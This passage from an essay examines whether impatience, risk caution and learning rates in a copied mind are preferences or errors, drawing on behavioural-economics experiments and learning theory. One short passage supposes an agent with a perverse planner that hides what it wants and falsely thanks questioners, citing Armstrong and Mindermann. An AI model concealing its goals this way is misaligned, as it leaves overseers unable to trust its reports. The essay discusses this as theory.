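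We could therefore know the copy's k exactly and still not be able to tell from its behaviour what it would do with the original's k. The theorem concerns behaviour in a single setting, and watching the copy in several would narrow the possibilities. But the copy's behaviour may not be enough to show that it has the original's values and merely discounts them differently.

### The inner rational agent

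Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that many ordinary choices have no right answer, even one that behaviour fails to reveal. They criticise a method that many economists use when people choose inconsistently, which is to treat some of the choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information and perfect self-control.

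In one experiment, researchers gave some students a coffee mug and asked what price they would sell it for. They asked other students to choose between the mug and various sums of money. The typical valuation was $7.12 in the first group and $3.12 in the second, although both groups could go home with the same things. The wording of the question is hardly a good reason to more than double the price, but that doesn't make either price correct.

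Infante and colleagues say that economists who look for the correct price imagine an "inner rational agent" with consistent preferences inside each person, surrounded by a psychological shell that distorts the person's choices. They see no evidence in psychology for such an agent. In their example, Joe takes cake or fruit, depending on which is at the front of a cafeteria counter. SuperReasoner is exactly like Joe except that he has unlimited intelligence, memory and self-control. He knows everything about the health benefits of fruit and the pleasure of cake, but this needn't establish which is better for him overall. If it doesn't, he can follow the same inclination as Joe without making an error in reasoning. Joe would then have no hidden preference for economists to uncover.

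Infante and colleagues apply the same criticism to attitudes to risk. Han Bleichrodt, Jose-Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker considered a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient's earlier answers to a survey about risky treatments suggest that she gives some probabilities more or less weight than expected utility theory allows. Bleichrodt and colleagues proposed that the doctor should choose using the plain probabilities instead of her weights. Infante and colleagues object that the patient made no error about probabilities. If we told her that an outcome had a 1 per cent chance and then asked her the chance, she would say 1 per cent. If Buchak is right about risk, the doctor would be discarding the patient's own way of pursuing her ends.

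The statistician Leonard Savage made the Allais choices when he first saw them, although they contradicted his own theory. He then asked himself whether he would rather have $500,000 for certain or a ten-in-eleven chance of $2.5 million. He preferred the certain sum, changed one of his earlier answers to match, and said he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues reply that Savage had three conflicting inclinations and trusted one more than the others. He was entitled to do so, but this didn't make it the only correct way to resolve the conflict.

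They allow economists to simplify people's preferences for practical purposes, just as someone mapping unemployment must choose one address for a worker with two homes. They also accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for the same electricity because the tariffs are confusing. We can rank those tariffs by price without knowing anything about the buyer's mind, but we can't rank $60 today and $100 in thirty days that way.

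*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends the economists by defining rationality as coherence among a person's attitudes, however those attitudes arose. A person's corrected preferences are the ones they would have if we changed their attitudes just enough to make them coherent, so we don't need to imagine an agent inside them. By this standard, the copy that discounts exponentially needs no correction and keeps its impatience. The naive agent at the gym needs correcting, but it could become coherent either by exercising or by not buying the membership, and it is unclear which would be the smaller change.

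### Evidence beyond behaviour

One reply to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems is that we can look inside the agent. They illustrate this themselves with two possible programs for Alice. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Anyone who reads the programs can tell which Alice wants the money, if the labels mean what they seem to mean. A brain has no labels, so neuroscientists must first work out what each signal represents. But if a brain computes the size of a reward in one place and reduces it for delay in another, that is evidence for one way of dividing its wants from its planning.

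We can also ask the copy what it wants, or explain its choice to it and see whether it changes its mind. This helps less than it seems to, because Armstrong and Mindermann define a policy as everything an agent would do, including how it would answer our questions. With a perverse enough planner, an agent that wants teaspoons could deny any interest in them and thank us for correcting its mistakes. To rule this out, we must assume that people usually say what they want and welcome help in getting it. These assumptions are also normative, but we rely on them whenever we talk to anyone.

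Even if no possible evidence could settle what the copy wants, there might still be a fact about it. No one will ever find out whether a particular Roman soldier had a toothache on a particular morning, but he either did or didn't. The theorems imply that there is no fact only if we also assume that wanting something is just a pattern in behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann don't claim this. They write of a "true" division between planner and reward, and hope that a few modest assumptions will be enough to find it.

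Infante and colleagues argue that there is sometimes no fact about which option a person wants more. Their argument applies only where the person's reasons fail to determine a choice, as with Joe, whose preference changes when someone moves the cake. If the exponential copy takes the $60 however we present the offer, their argument gives no reason to deny that it wants the $60 more. The hyperbolic copy is more like Joe, because moving both payments to next year reverses its choice.

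## Experiments that try to tell a preference from a mistake

The cautious copy takes a sure $40 rather than a coin flip for $100. Suppose we instead offer it either $40 or half of $100, both for certain. There is now no risk to avoid, so if the copy still takes the $40, it is making a mistake, and it may have made the same mistake about the coin flip. If it takes the $50, its caution was probably about risk. We could test the impatient copy similarly by replacing the delay with some arithmetic and paying at once.

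Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't separate wants from errors, so these tests also need an assumption. The only one they need is that people prefer more money to less when every payment is certain and immediate, which is very safe to assume.

### Lotteries without risk

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, ran such a test with 184 people, who put a value on sets of a hundred boxes. In one set, ten boxes contained $25 each and the other ninety were empty. Participants valued the set under two rules. In the lottery, Oprea would open one box at random and pay what was inside. In its "deterministic mirror", he would open every box and pay a hundredth of the total, which for this set is always $2.50. Each participant valued twelve lotteries and their twelve mirrors.

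People tend to value a lottery at more than its average payoff when the chance of a gain is small and at less when that chance is large, as Kahneman and Tversky's subjects did. With losses they do the opposite. Oprea's participants followed this pattern with both the lotteries and the mirrors, although a mirror that pays $2.50 should be worth $2.50 to anyone. Across the tasks, the pattern was on average 97 per cent as strong with the mirrors as with the lotteries.

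Participants even seemed to fear losses that could not happen. They wanted the gain to be between one and a half times and twice as large as the loss before they would accept an even chance of either. The mirror of an even chance to win $12 or lose $10 is a certain gain of $1, but on average participants turned down small certain gains like this one. Their loss aversion was about 80 per cent as strong in mirrors as in lotteries.

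Participants who showed the pattern strongly in one kind of task tended to show it strongly in the other (correlation 0.62). If the pattern expresses an attitude to risk, everyone should show it in lotteries but not in mirrors, yet only 14 per cent did. Oprea concluded that much of the pattern comes from complexity. Working out what a set of boxes is worth takes effort, so people use rough shortcuts that bias their answers in a predictable direction. The arithmetic doesn't seem to be the obstacle, since using four boxes instead of a hundred made little difference.

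Oprea claims that the prices people put on lotteries are a poor guide to their risk preferences, not that they have no such preferences. When he tested university students and multiplied the stakes by five, the usual pattern became weaker in the lotteries and even weaker in the mirrors. In that test, loss aversion was only 54 per cent as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, so part of it may be a real dislike of losing.

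### The dispute over confused participants

Before they began, participants answered four practice questions about each rule. In one, they had to give the chance of being paid $16 when fifty boxes held $16 each and fifty were empty. The answer is 50 per cent for the lottery and zero for the mirror, because the mirror always pays $8.

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed Oprea's data in 2025 and found that 75 per cent of participants had got at least one practice question wrong. Among the remaining quarter, the median participant valued the mirrors at or very near what the mirrors paid out, but still valued the lotteries in the usual way. Banki and colleagues inferred that many of the participants who had made errors in practice had mistaken the mirrors for lotteries. Someone who makes that mistake will show the same attitude to risk in both tasks, so the results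 will look as though risk made no difference.

Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, argues that the median does not reflect the participants who answer wrongly. Even among participants who made no practice errors, about three quarters of the wrong answers on mirrors are in the usual direction, so the average still shows the pattern. The correlation between mirrors and lotteries is also about as strong in this group. He adds that the practice questions were meant to teach the rules. Participants had to correct each error before continuing, and their error rate on the mirror questions fell by more than half between the first and the last. Only 10 per cent gave answers that suggested confusion with a lottery on all three questions that could reveal it.

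Both sides are right about their chosen statistic. Most of the careful participants valued mirrors correctly, and those who didn't erred in a consistent direction. But even random answers would produce that pattern, because a set of boxes worth $2.50 leaves far more room for answers that are too high than too low, and a set worth $22.50 does the reverse. Andersson and colleagues found the same problem with lists of gambles. Oprea accepts the point but regards careless answers as one of the shortcuts he set out to study, while Banki and colleagues call them measurement error. Either way, we can't learn what a person cares about from these answers.

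Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that riskless tasks can produce the pattern but objects to Oprea's conclusion that the pattern isn't a preference. Oprea uses "preference" only for a ranking that reflects a person's welfare, whereas economists usually mean whatever ranking a person's choices reveal, sensible or not. The pattern is plainly a preference in the usual sense. Oprea's claim is true in his own sense but not new, because Kahneman and Tversky already thought the pattern irrational and traced it to general principles of perception. Wakker compares Oprea's inference to denying that we are human because we share 97 per cent of our genes with apes.

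This is a good defence of Kahneman and Tversky's theory as a description of how people choose. It doesn't make the pattern a value in the sense used here, and Wakker doesn't want it to. He was one of the three economists who proposed that the doctor correct for the unconscious patient's weighting of probabilities.

### Payments that shrink instead of arriving late

Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, applied the same idea to delay. They asked 500 people to value delayed payments, such as $50 in twelve months, and immediate payments that had been "shrunk", such as $50 reduced twelve times by 4 per cent. The shrunk payment is worth $50 × 0.96¹², or about $30.64. An exponential discounter with a monthly γ of 0.96 would have to do the same calculation to value the delayed payment.

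Participants undervalued payments that shrank only a few times and overvalued those that shrank many times. They therefore seemed to discount hyperbolically, although these payments involved no delay. With real delays, the share of its value that a payment lost per year fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year of delay. With shrinking payments, the corresponding fall was 4.8 points, 86 per cent as large. Enke and colleagues made this comparison using only the task each participant did first, so confusion between the two tasks is a less likely explanation here.

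Two further experiments supported the same conclusion. Among people who reported no doubt about their choices and repeated them consistently, the decline in impatience was only a tenth as strong as among the rest. When the researchers wrote dates or sums as puzzles, such as $40 as (4 × 8/2) + (8 × 9/2) − 12, and set a time limit, the hyperbolic pattern grew stronger. A person's measured k may therefore partly reflect how badly they compound percentages, and a k estimated from delays of a few weeks may make them look more impatient than they are.

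But these results concern the shape of the discount curve and don't show whether people have any pure time preference. In the shrinking task the rules set the discount rate at 4 per cent a step, so participants' own rates, if they have any, are irrelevant. Participants who had no doubts about their choices still discounted delayed payments, at a nearly constant rate. Some may have been thinking of interest or the risk of not being paid, and Enke and colleagues take no position on whether choices about money measure true time preference.

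One departure from exponential discounting also survived. When the researchers delayed both payments by the same four to six months, participants became more patient, and their implied annual discounting fell by about 4 percentage points. An arithmetic error should have produced the same effect when both payments shrank a few more times, but there participants became about 4 points less patient. The effect was also no stronger in people who doubted their choices. It is much smaller than the hyperbolic curve would imply, but it is the same change of mind that made the hyperbolic copy hard to classify.

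### Understanding, judging and optimising

In *When Are Decisions Improvable*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) evaluated tests for telling preferences from mistakes, using experiments with more than 4,000 subjects and 74,000 decisions. They call a person's choice improvable if someone who had the same information, knew everything the person cared about and never miscalculated would have chosen differently for them. They avoid the word "mistake" because a shortcut can lead to a worse option and still be worth taking for the effort it saves.

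They divide choosing into three parts. Characterization is working out what the options are and what each could lead to. Judgment is deciding what makes one set of consequences better than another. Optimization is finding the option that is best by that standard. In symbols, a person has a set of options X, and F(y | x, I) gives the probabilities of the consequences y if they choose x with information I. The best choice is the x in X that maximises

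u(F(· | x, I)),

where u represents the person's objectives. Characterization fails if the person has the wrong options or the wrong probabilities in mind. Judgment fails if they pursue some other objective v instead of u. Optimization fails if they don't pick the option that scores highest.

Characterization and optimization thus depend on capacities, while a person's values belong in u. Because u applies to the whole spread of probabilities, it could also contain Buchak's risk function, or Stefánsson and Bradley's desires about chances. An experiment that rules out misunderstanding and miscalculation therefore can't show whether a person wants to be cautious or is cautious as a way of pursuing what they want.

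Bernheim and colleagues ask what evidence could show that someone who understood everything and optimized perfectly should have had a different objective. They consider the claim that people drink too many sugary drinks because they give too little weight to health. To prove it, we might show that these people care about their health but don't think of it when they buy a drink, that they underestimate the risks, or that they don't realise what diabetes would do to their lives. Any of these findings would be a good reason to call the choice improvable, but it would show a failure to see the consequences rather than a mistaken objective. If a man knows all of this and still thinks the pleasure is worth it, we have no further fact to show him.

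His own regret doesn't settle whether he gave his health the right weight when he drank. If he regrets the drinks because illness is worse than he imagined, he misjudged the consequences. If illness is exactly as he imagined and he regrets them anyway, he gives his health a different weight now than he did then, and his regret doesn't show which weight was right.

The same difficulty arises with the copy that takes the $60. It says it plans to save for old age, and we can point out if its choices undermine that plan. If it replies that it has noticed and would still rather have the money today, we could say that the original would have waited, but that wouldn't show that the copy is making a mistake.

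Bernheim and colleagues therefore look for errors only in characterization and optimization, and accept a person's judgment. They appeal partly to the liberal principle that we need strong evidence before we overrule people's choices. This principle is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. It is reasonable for governments, but it means an attitude can pass every test merely because nobody has found anything wrong with it.

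### Three tests that contradict one another

In the main experiment, 999 people chose between bags of coloured tickets, and the researchers would then draw a ticket. A typical choice was between a sure $23 and an 80 per cent chance of $30. That gamble pays $24 on average, and across the experiment the sure sum was a dollar above the gamble's average about as often as it was a dollar below. Someone who chose by average payoff would therefore take the sure sum half the time, but participants took it about three quarters of the time.

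The researchers also divided all the chances by five, so participants chose between a 20 per cent chance of $23 and a 16 per cent chance of $30. Expected utility theory implies that this can't change anyone's preference, because the difference in expected utility shrinks to a fifth but the same option still has the higher value. But participants chose the safer option about 15 percentage points less often. Economists call this the common ratio effect, and it resembles the Allais choices.

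Bernheim and colleagues used three methods to find out whether these two patterns were errors.

The most direct method was to check whether participants understood the options. For each option, they filled in a table with the chance of drawing each colour and what it would pay. They got 11 per cent of the tables for lotteries wrong. Participants took the sure sum 75 per cent of the time when they had filled in the lottery's table correctly just before choosing, compared with 67 per cent when they had made an error. The common ratio effect was also larger with correct tables. Misunderstanding the lotteries therefore doesn't explain the preference for the sure sum or the common ratio effect.

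Participants also rated their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100. They took the safer option in 43 per cent of the choices they rated below 50, compared with 78 per cent of the others, and the common ratio effect was reversed in the low-confidence choices. If low confidence is a sign of error, the risky choices look more like mistakes than the cautious ones do.

The remaining method was Oprea's. In the riskless version of a task, every ticket in a bag paid the same amount, which participants had to work out from a formula such as 0.8 × $30, so the choice was now between $23 and $24. Participants who filled in their tables only after making all their choices picked the option corresponding to the sure sum 64 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent in the real lotteries. The riskless choices even showed a "common ratio effect" of 14 points, compared with 17 in the lotteries, which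 suggests that, by this method, caution is the mistake.

To find out what low confidence meant, the researchers asked 600 new participants to explain it. For half of the lottery choices they explained, the main reason was that the chosen option might turn out badly. For only 22 per cent of these choices, compared with 52 per cent in riskless tasks, the main reason implied a poor decision, such as not having understood the options or having used a doubtful shortcut. People who gamble know they may lose, and they say they are less confident even if they would make the same choice again.

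This casts some doubt on the reports of uncertainty that Enke and colleagues used, since more precise wording borrowed from their work didn't remove the problem. Someone valuing a delayed payment may be unsure how they will feel when it comes without thinking they have chosen badly. But the doubt doesn't affect the shrinking payments, where the errors are clear without anyone having to report them.

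### The riskless pattern without the confusion

People could behave alike in lotteries and riskless tasks for several reasons. Caution about lotteries would be an error if people misread both tasks in the same way, took the same shortcuts or made the same calculation mistakes. It need not be an error if they mistook the riskless task for a lottery, relied on their feelings about lotteries to avoid the arithmetic, or distrusted their own arithmetic and so avoided the option that depended on it.

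Bernheim and colleagues could tell from the tables who had mistaken a riskless task for a lottery, because these participants wrote down different payments for different tickets. The researchers also ran versions with a prominent reminder that the task involved no risk, and a version in Oprea's format, in which they would add up all the tickets and divide by 100. The percentages below are for choices in which one option was a plain sum of money. In the riskless tasks, "safe" means the option that would have been safe in the matching lottery, and 50 per cent means people leaned neither way.

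| Group or version | Safe option, lotteries | "Safe" option, riskless tasks | Wrong choices, all riskless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables filled in after all choices | 76% | 64% | 24% |
| Tables filled in before each choice | 74% | 55% | 11% |
| Same, riskless task taken for a lottery | – | 71% | 35% |
| Same, riskless task recognised | – | 53% | 7% |
| Reminder that there is no risk | 77% | 56% | 20% |
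| Oprea's format | 78% | 60% | 31% |
| Oprea's format with a reminder | 76% | 53% | 27% |
| Oprea's format, no comprehension errors | 81% | 49% | 8% |

Once people understand that the riskless tasks involve no risk, their caution in those tasks shrinks or disappears, but their caution about the lotteries hardly changes. In Oprea's format with a reminder, people still chose wrongly 27 per cent of the time, but their errors were no longer biased much towards the "safe" option.

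These results count against two of Oprea's replies. He suggested that practice errors identify careless people, who use the same shortcuts everywhere. If so, people who make no practice errors should be less cautious about lotteries. In his own data they showed the usual pattern somewhat less strongly, but in Bernheim and colleagues' experiments they were slightly more cautious. He also argued that correcting the practice errors had removed the confusion. In the main experiment, however, people who made practice errors were more likely to misread the riskless tasks later, even though the researchers had corrected them.

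Other results are evidence against shared slips and shared shortcuts. When participants recognised a riskless task, 88 per cent of their tables contained no miscalculation. The researchers simulated people who made the remaining miscalculations and then always chose the larger figure. The simulated people took the "safe" option 52 per cent of the time, close to an even split. In the experiment with reminders, 82 per cent of participants said they had done calculations for the riskless tasks but only 48 per cent for the lotteries, so they were probably not treating the two alike.

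A small lean remained even among people who knew that there was no risk. Part of it seems to come from distrust of their own arithmetic. In a further experiment, participants chose the larger payment 93 per cent of the time when it was a plain number and only the smaller one required a calculation, but 84 per cent of the time when the larger one required the calculation. They were being cautious about the risk of miscalculating, which doesn't show that their caution about lotteries is an error.

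This also weakens the argument from correlation. Oprea found that the same people depart from the average payoff in mirrors and in lotteries, even among those who made no practice errors. But someone who dislikes risk and is unsure of a sum will be cautious in both, and so will someone who values a mirror by imagining it as a lottery. In each case, the person's attitude to lotteries causes the error in the mirror, but the correlation looks the same as it would if one error affected both tasks.

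### Caution and impatience that remain

Caution about small gambles is the best supported of the candidate preferences. It persists in people who can state every chance and payoff correctly, and it largely vanishes when they see that there is no risk. The prizes were only $30, so by Rabin's argument a curved utility for money is unlikely to be the main cause. If this caution is a preference, it is more likely to be a desire about chances or a way of pursuing ends. A risk function would need a different shape from r(p) = p² to produce the common ratio effect, because squaring preserves the ratio between the two options when we divide both chances by five.

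The evidence is not conclusive. In the riskless tasks, a quarter of the wrong choices came from people who had filled in their tables correctly, so checking what people understand misses some errors, and it probably misses more in lotteries. The check could also miss the rough sense of number that Khaw and colleagues described. That imprecision should matter most when people judge by feel, and about half of the participants did no calculations for the lotteries, while most did them for the riskless tasks. We would learn more by asking the same people to calculate each gamble's average payoff before they choose. If they remained as cautious, a poor sense of number would be a less likely explanation.

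There is a weaker case for counting loss aversion and the overvaluing of small chances as preferences. Both appeared in Oprea's mirrors, and Bernheim and colleagues tested neither directly. Even Wakker, who defends them as descriptions of how people choose, considers them irrational.

In choices about time, most of the hyperbolic shape looks like an error in combining sums and delays. A steady discount rate and a small extra pull towards immediate payments remain. The steady rate remains partly because the shrinking payments could not test it. If an exponential copy that takes the $60 valued every shrinking payment correctly, we would know only that its impatience didn't come from bad arithmetic.

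## Whether a learning rate has a correct setting

When someone is estimating a quantity that changes over time, we can often calculate how far each new observation should move the estimate. A learner that moves it by any other amount will make larger errors on average, whatever its goals. We have no similar way to calculate how much a person should mind waiting thirty days. The learning rate therefore looks more like a capacity than the discount rate or risk attitude does.

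### The best rate in a changing world

Suppose a baker wants to predict how many loaves she will sell each day. Her sales vary around the underlying demand with a variance of 100, or about ten loaves either way. Demand drifts at random with a variance of 1, or about one loaf a day. She sees only the sales, so she has to estimate current demand from them.

Let P be the variance of her error before she sees the day's sales. The best learning rate weights the old estimate and the new figure by their precision, as Gabaix and Laibson's agent did with its impressions:

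α = P / (P + 100).

Each day's sales reduce her uncertainty from P to (1 − α)P, and overnight drift adds 1. After many days the two changes balance, with P at about 10.5 and the best rate at about 0.10. If she moves to a holiday resort where demand drifts with a variance of 25, P settles at about 64 and the best rate is about 0.39. Engineers call this method the Kalman filter. *A simple model for learning in volatile environments* explains that the rate the filter settles on depends only on how quickly the quantity changes and how noisy our observations of it are.

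The original in our puzzle has a learning rate of 0.1, and one of the copies has 0.5. If q is the variance of the drift, a learner with a fixed rate α has an average squared error of (100α² + q) / (α(2 − α)).

| Learner | Village (drift variance 1) | Resort (drift variance 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, α = 0.1 | 10.5 | 137 |
| Copy, α = 0.5 | 34.7 | 66.7 |
| Best fixed rate | 10.5 (α ≈ 0.10) | 64.0 (α ≈ 0.39) |

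The copying error would ruin a village baker's forecasts and greatly improve a resort baker's. In either place, both bakers would agree on whose forecasts were better.

A real learner must also discover what kind of environment it is in, and *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity* points out that an efficient learner has to estimate both the noise and the speed of change. Both produce surprises, but more noise calls for a lower learning rate and faster change for a higher one. *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology* simulates learners that can represent only one of the two. Those that can't represent noise mistake it for change, so they learn faster as outcomes get noisier. Those that can't represent change make the opposite mistake and learn more slowly as the world changes faster. Both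 kinds of learner are trying to predict well, so they fail by their own standard.

### How well people adjust

In *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world* (2007), Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues tested whether people change their learning rate when they should. Eighteen volunteers repeatedly bet on blue or green. In a stable phase of 120 trials, blue was correct 75 per cent of the time. In a volatile phase of 170 trials, the better colour was correct 80 per cent of the time, but it switched between blue and green every 30 or 40 trials. Half the volunteers had the volatile phase first.

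Volunteers learned faster in the volatile phase, and their average rates were close to those of an ideal learner that saw the same outcomes. The researchers did not fit the ideal learner's rate to anyone's behaviour, yet it predicted the volunteers' choices better than simpler models with a learning rate fitted to each person, or even to each person in each phase.

Later results are less consistent. In *Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World*, average learning rates rose from 0.39 with no volatility to 0.55 with a little and 0.75 with a lot. But *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* calls the evidence equivocal, because some experiments have found lower rates in more volatile conditions. Pulcu and Browning (2025), in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, note that there is less evidence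 that people respond sensibly to noise than to volatility.

Cook, Swart and colleagues (2019), in *Catecholaminergic modulation of meta-learning*, tested whether a drug could improve how people adjust their learning rates. On one day 102 healthy young adults took 20 mg of methylphenidate, the drug in Ritalin, which prolongs the action of dopamine and noradrenaline. On another day they took a placebo, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which was which. They then chose between two colours on 120 trials. Each colour's chance of being correct stayed the same for 50 to 60 trials in stable phases and changed every 10 to 30 trials in volatile ones. A frame around one of the colours also served as advice, and its reliability varied over time.

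| Average learning rate from own experience | Stable phases | Volatile phases |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 0.331 | 0.329 |
| Methylphenidate | 0.299 | 0.353 |
| Ideal learner | 0.16 | 0.21 |

On the placebo, the volunteers did not adjust their learning rate. On the drug, they adjusted it by about 0.05, as much as the ideal learner did. Cook and colleagues conclude that the drug improves people's ability to adapt. But the volunteers still learned too fast in both phases, and in the volatile phases the drug if anything moved them further from the ideal rate. The drug had no significant effect on how they learned about the advice. They chose the better colour 69 per cent of the time with or without the drug, partly because success depended more on how they balanced the advice against their own experience.

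Another stimulant seems to help some people more than others. As its title says, *Methamphetamine-induced adaptation of learning rate dynamics depend on baseline performance*.

Given these experiments, copying a person's learning rate would mean copying the way they adjust α, rather than a single value of it. An emulation with slightly wrong chemistry might match the original on an ordinary day but fail to learn faster when its circumstances changed. The emulation would probably see that as a fault if someone pointed it out.

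### Which errors matter more

The Kalman filter minimises the average squared error, which treats all errors of the same size as equally bad. Suppose a chain of bakeries has to use one learning rate in all its shops, half of them in villages and half in resorts. If errors matter equally everywhere, the best single rate is about 0.30. If an error at a resort matters ten times as much as the same error in a village, the best rate is about 0.38. If the village error matters ten times as much, it is about 0.16. The chain therefore has to decide how much errors in each place matter before it can choose the best rate.

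However, the chain has this problem only because its software is crude. Better software would use 0.10 in the villages and 0.39 in the resorts, and the relative costs would no longer matter. People who hardly adjust their rate, like Cook and colleagues' volunteers on the placebo, are in the same position. What they care about affects which rate is best for them because they have a limited ability to adjust it.

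Guessing too high can also be worse than guessing too low, or the reverse. A baker who hates throwing bread away should bake fewer loaves than she expects to sell, but her dislike of waste is no reason to change how she forms that expectation. If the noise and drift are normally distributed, she should keep her learning rate at 0.10 and subtract a fixed number of loaves from her estimate. An ideal learner can therefore form its estimates without using its values, and use them only when deciding how to act.

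### Caution in belief

William James thought that values come in earlier than this. In *The Will to Believe* (1896) he distinguished the aim of believing what is true from the aim of avoiding false beliefs. The two conflict, because someone who believes nothing makes no errors but also misses every truth. The mathematician W. K. Clifford had argued that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. James replied that Clifford was more afraid of error than of missing the truth, and that no evidence could show this fear to be the right one.

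Suppose a true belief is worth 1, a false belief is worth −c, and having no opinion is worth 0. Someone who gives a claim a probability of p gains p − c(1 − p) on average by believing it, so they should believe it if p is above c/(1 + c). This threshold is 50 per cent if c is 1 and 80 per cent if c is 4, so two people who both think a claim 70 per cent likely can reasonably differ about whether to believe it.

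They still agree about the probability, so this does not yet affect how fast they learn. Rudolf Carnap found a similar freedom in the probabilities themselves. In *The Continuum of Inductive Methods* (1952) he studied rules for predicting the next trial from earlier ones. If an outcome has occurred s times in n trials, and there are k possible kinds of outcome, its probability on the next trial is

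(s + λ/k) / (n + λ).

Here λ (lambda) acts like a number of imaginary earlier trials, divided equally among the possible outcomes. Suppose a treatment can succeed or fail, and it has succeeded in its first three trials. The probability of a fourth success is 4/5, or 0.80, if λ = 2, and 13/23, or about 0.57, if λ = 20.

Carnap's rule is also a learning rule of the kind used throughout. After n trials, the next outcome moves the estimate by a fraction 1/(n + λ + 1) of the prediction error. The person with λ = 2 starts with a learning rate of a third, and the person with λ = 20 starts with about a twentieth. Both rates fall as evidence accumulates, and their estimates converge. After 900 successes in 1,000 trials, the two people put the chance of another success at 0.899 and 0.892.

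Carnap did not think logic alone could determine λ, and he compared choosing it to choosing a tool. He also worked out which λ would give the smallest average squared error in a given world. If the treatment's true success rate is 90 per cent, the best λ is about 0.56. If it is 60 per cent, the best λ is 24. So there is a correct setting, but to find it we would need to know the success rate, which is what we are trying to learn. Experience with similar treatments can help, though we must first decide how quickly to learn from it.

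Richard Pettigrew, who criticised Buchak's theory of risk, thinks people can reasonably make this kind of choice based on their attitude to risk. In *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality* (2022), he assumes everyone wants their degrees of belief to be accurate. Suppose inaccuracy is the squared distance from the truth, where 1 means true and 0 means false. A degree of belief of 0.5 has an inaccuracy of 0.25 whether the claim is true or false. For a degree of belief of 0.8, the inaccuracy is 0.04 if the claim is true and 0.64 if it is false. Someone who considers only the worst case should start at 0.5. Someone who gives the best case a weight of 0.8 and the worst a weight of 0.2 should start at 0.8 or, just as reasonably, at 0.2. Where each person starts then affects what they believe after seeing the same evidence.

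Four trials can produce sixteen different sequences of success and failure. An extremely cautious person who guards against the worst case by giving each sequence the same probability will still think, after three successes, that the fourth trial is as likely to fail as to succeed. This is Carnap's rule with an infinite λ. Such a person never learns from experience, and few of us would accept that as just a difference in temperament.

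Within more ordinary limits, Pettigrew's account treats a learning rate much like Buchak's risk function, as a way of pursuing an aim that everyone shares. Suppose the original has λ = 20 and a copy has λ = 2. If we explain the difference to the copy, it won't find that it has miscalculated. It remembers the same three successes as the original but gives them more weight when predicting what comes next. The village baker with a rate of 0.5, however, can see that her rate is too high once she knows how slowly demand drifts.

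### Caution from unequal learning rates

So far, each learner has responded equally to good and bad surprises. Suppose a copy has a learning rate of 0.1 when a reward is better than it expected and 0.2 when it is worse, and it plays a coin flip for $100 or nothing many times. If its estimate of the flip's value is V, a win raises V by 0.1(100 − V) and a loss lowers it by 0.2V. These changes balance when V is about $33, which is the estimate's long-run average. The copy will therefore usually choose a sure $40 over the flip, although it values every dollar equally. It may still gamble after two wins in a row, because fixed learning rates keep its estimate moving, typically about $13 above or below the average.

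Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, used this idea to make learning programs sensitive to risk by transforming the prediction errors and leaving the rewards unchanged. A proof by Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues (2025), in *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles*, implies that the copy's estimate settles at $33.33 if both rates shrink gradually and keep the same ratio.

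They also prove that this is the value the gamble would have for a certain kind of person in a theory that the economist Faruk Gul published in 1991. Gul's person compares each result with the value they had placed on the gamble, and minds disappointment more than they enjoy a pleasant surprise. If disappointment counts double, the value V of the coin flip satisfies

½(100 − V) = 2 × ½V,

which again gives $33.33. An economist would describe this person by what they mind, and a psychologist could describe the same choices by how they learn.

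Bellini and colleagues' mathematics also shows when unequal rates are correct. If errors from guessing too high count double, the estimate of $33.33 minimises the average squared error, at 3,333 compared with 3,750 for an estimate of $50. The ideal baker could leave her dislike of waste out of her forecasts and subtract some loaves afterwards. A simpler creature that stores only one number for each option has to include the harm of disappointment in that number, and unequal learning rates do this.

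We could test which description fits the copy by telling it what the flip pays on average, as we would tell someone who had misread the odds. If it still takes the $40, it may dislike disappointment, or it may be acting on a habit that the explanation hasn't changed. To tell which, we could ask whether it wants to lose its reluctance to gamble.

Even equal learning rates can produce caution. After bad luck with a gamble, a learner's estimate falls, so it plays less often and doesn't discover that the estimate is too low. After good luck, it keeps playing and soon corrects the estimate. A higher learning rate makes the estimate swing further, so the copy with a rate of 0.5 would tend to avoid gambles more than the original does. An observer who saw only the copy's choices might conclude that the copying process had changed its attitude to risk.

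*Neural Prediction Errors Reveal a Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement-Learning Process in the Human Brain* (Niv, Edlund and colleagues, 2012) compared these explanations in 16 people. Participants learned by experience what several slot machines paid. One always paid 20 cents, and another paid 40 cents or nothing with equal probability. On some trials only one machine was available, so participants couldn't avoid the risky one altogether. For 15 of the 16, a model with unequal learning rates fitted the choices better than one with a curved utility for money.

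The imbalance between a person's two rates also correlated at 0.90 with how often they chose the sure 20 cents. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers estimated the rates from the same choices. The curvature in the rival model tracked people's caution about as closely. The unequal rates have better support from their more accurate predictions of the choices from trial to trial.

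A recent test gives more mixed support. In *Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning Explains Human Choice Patterns in Decision-making Under Risk*, Shahdoust, Cowan and colleagues (2026) had 47 people guess whether their card was higher than an opponent's, for imaginary stakes of 50 cents. A model with unequal learning rates for good and bad surprises best fit the choices of 31 participants. But the estimated rate for bad surprises was imprecise and often near zero, which would make someone less cautious. Shahdoust and colleagues accept that some of this imbalance may reflect a habit of repeating earlier choices.

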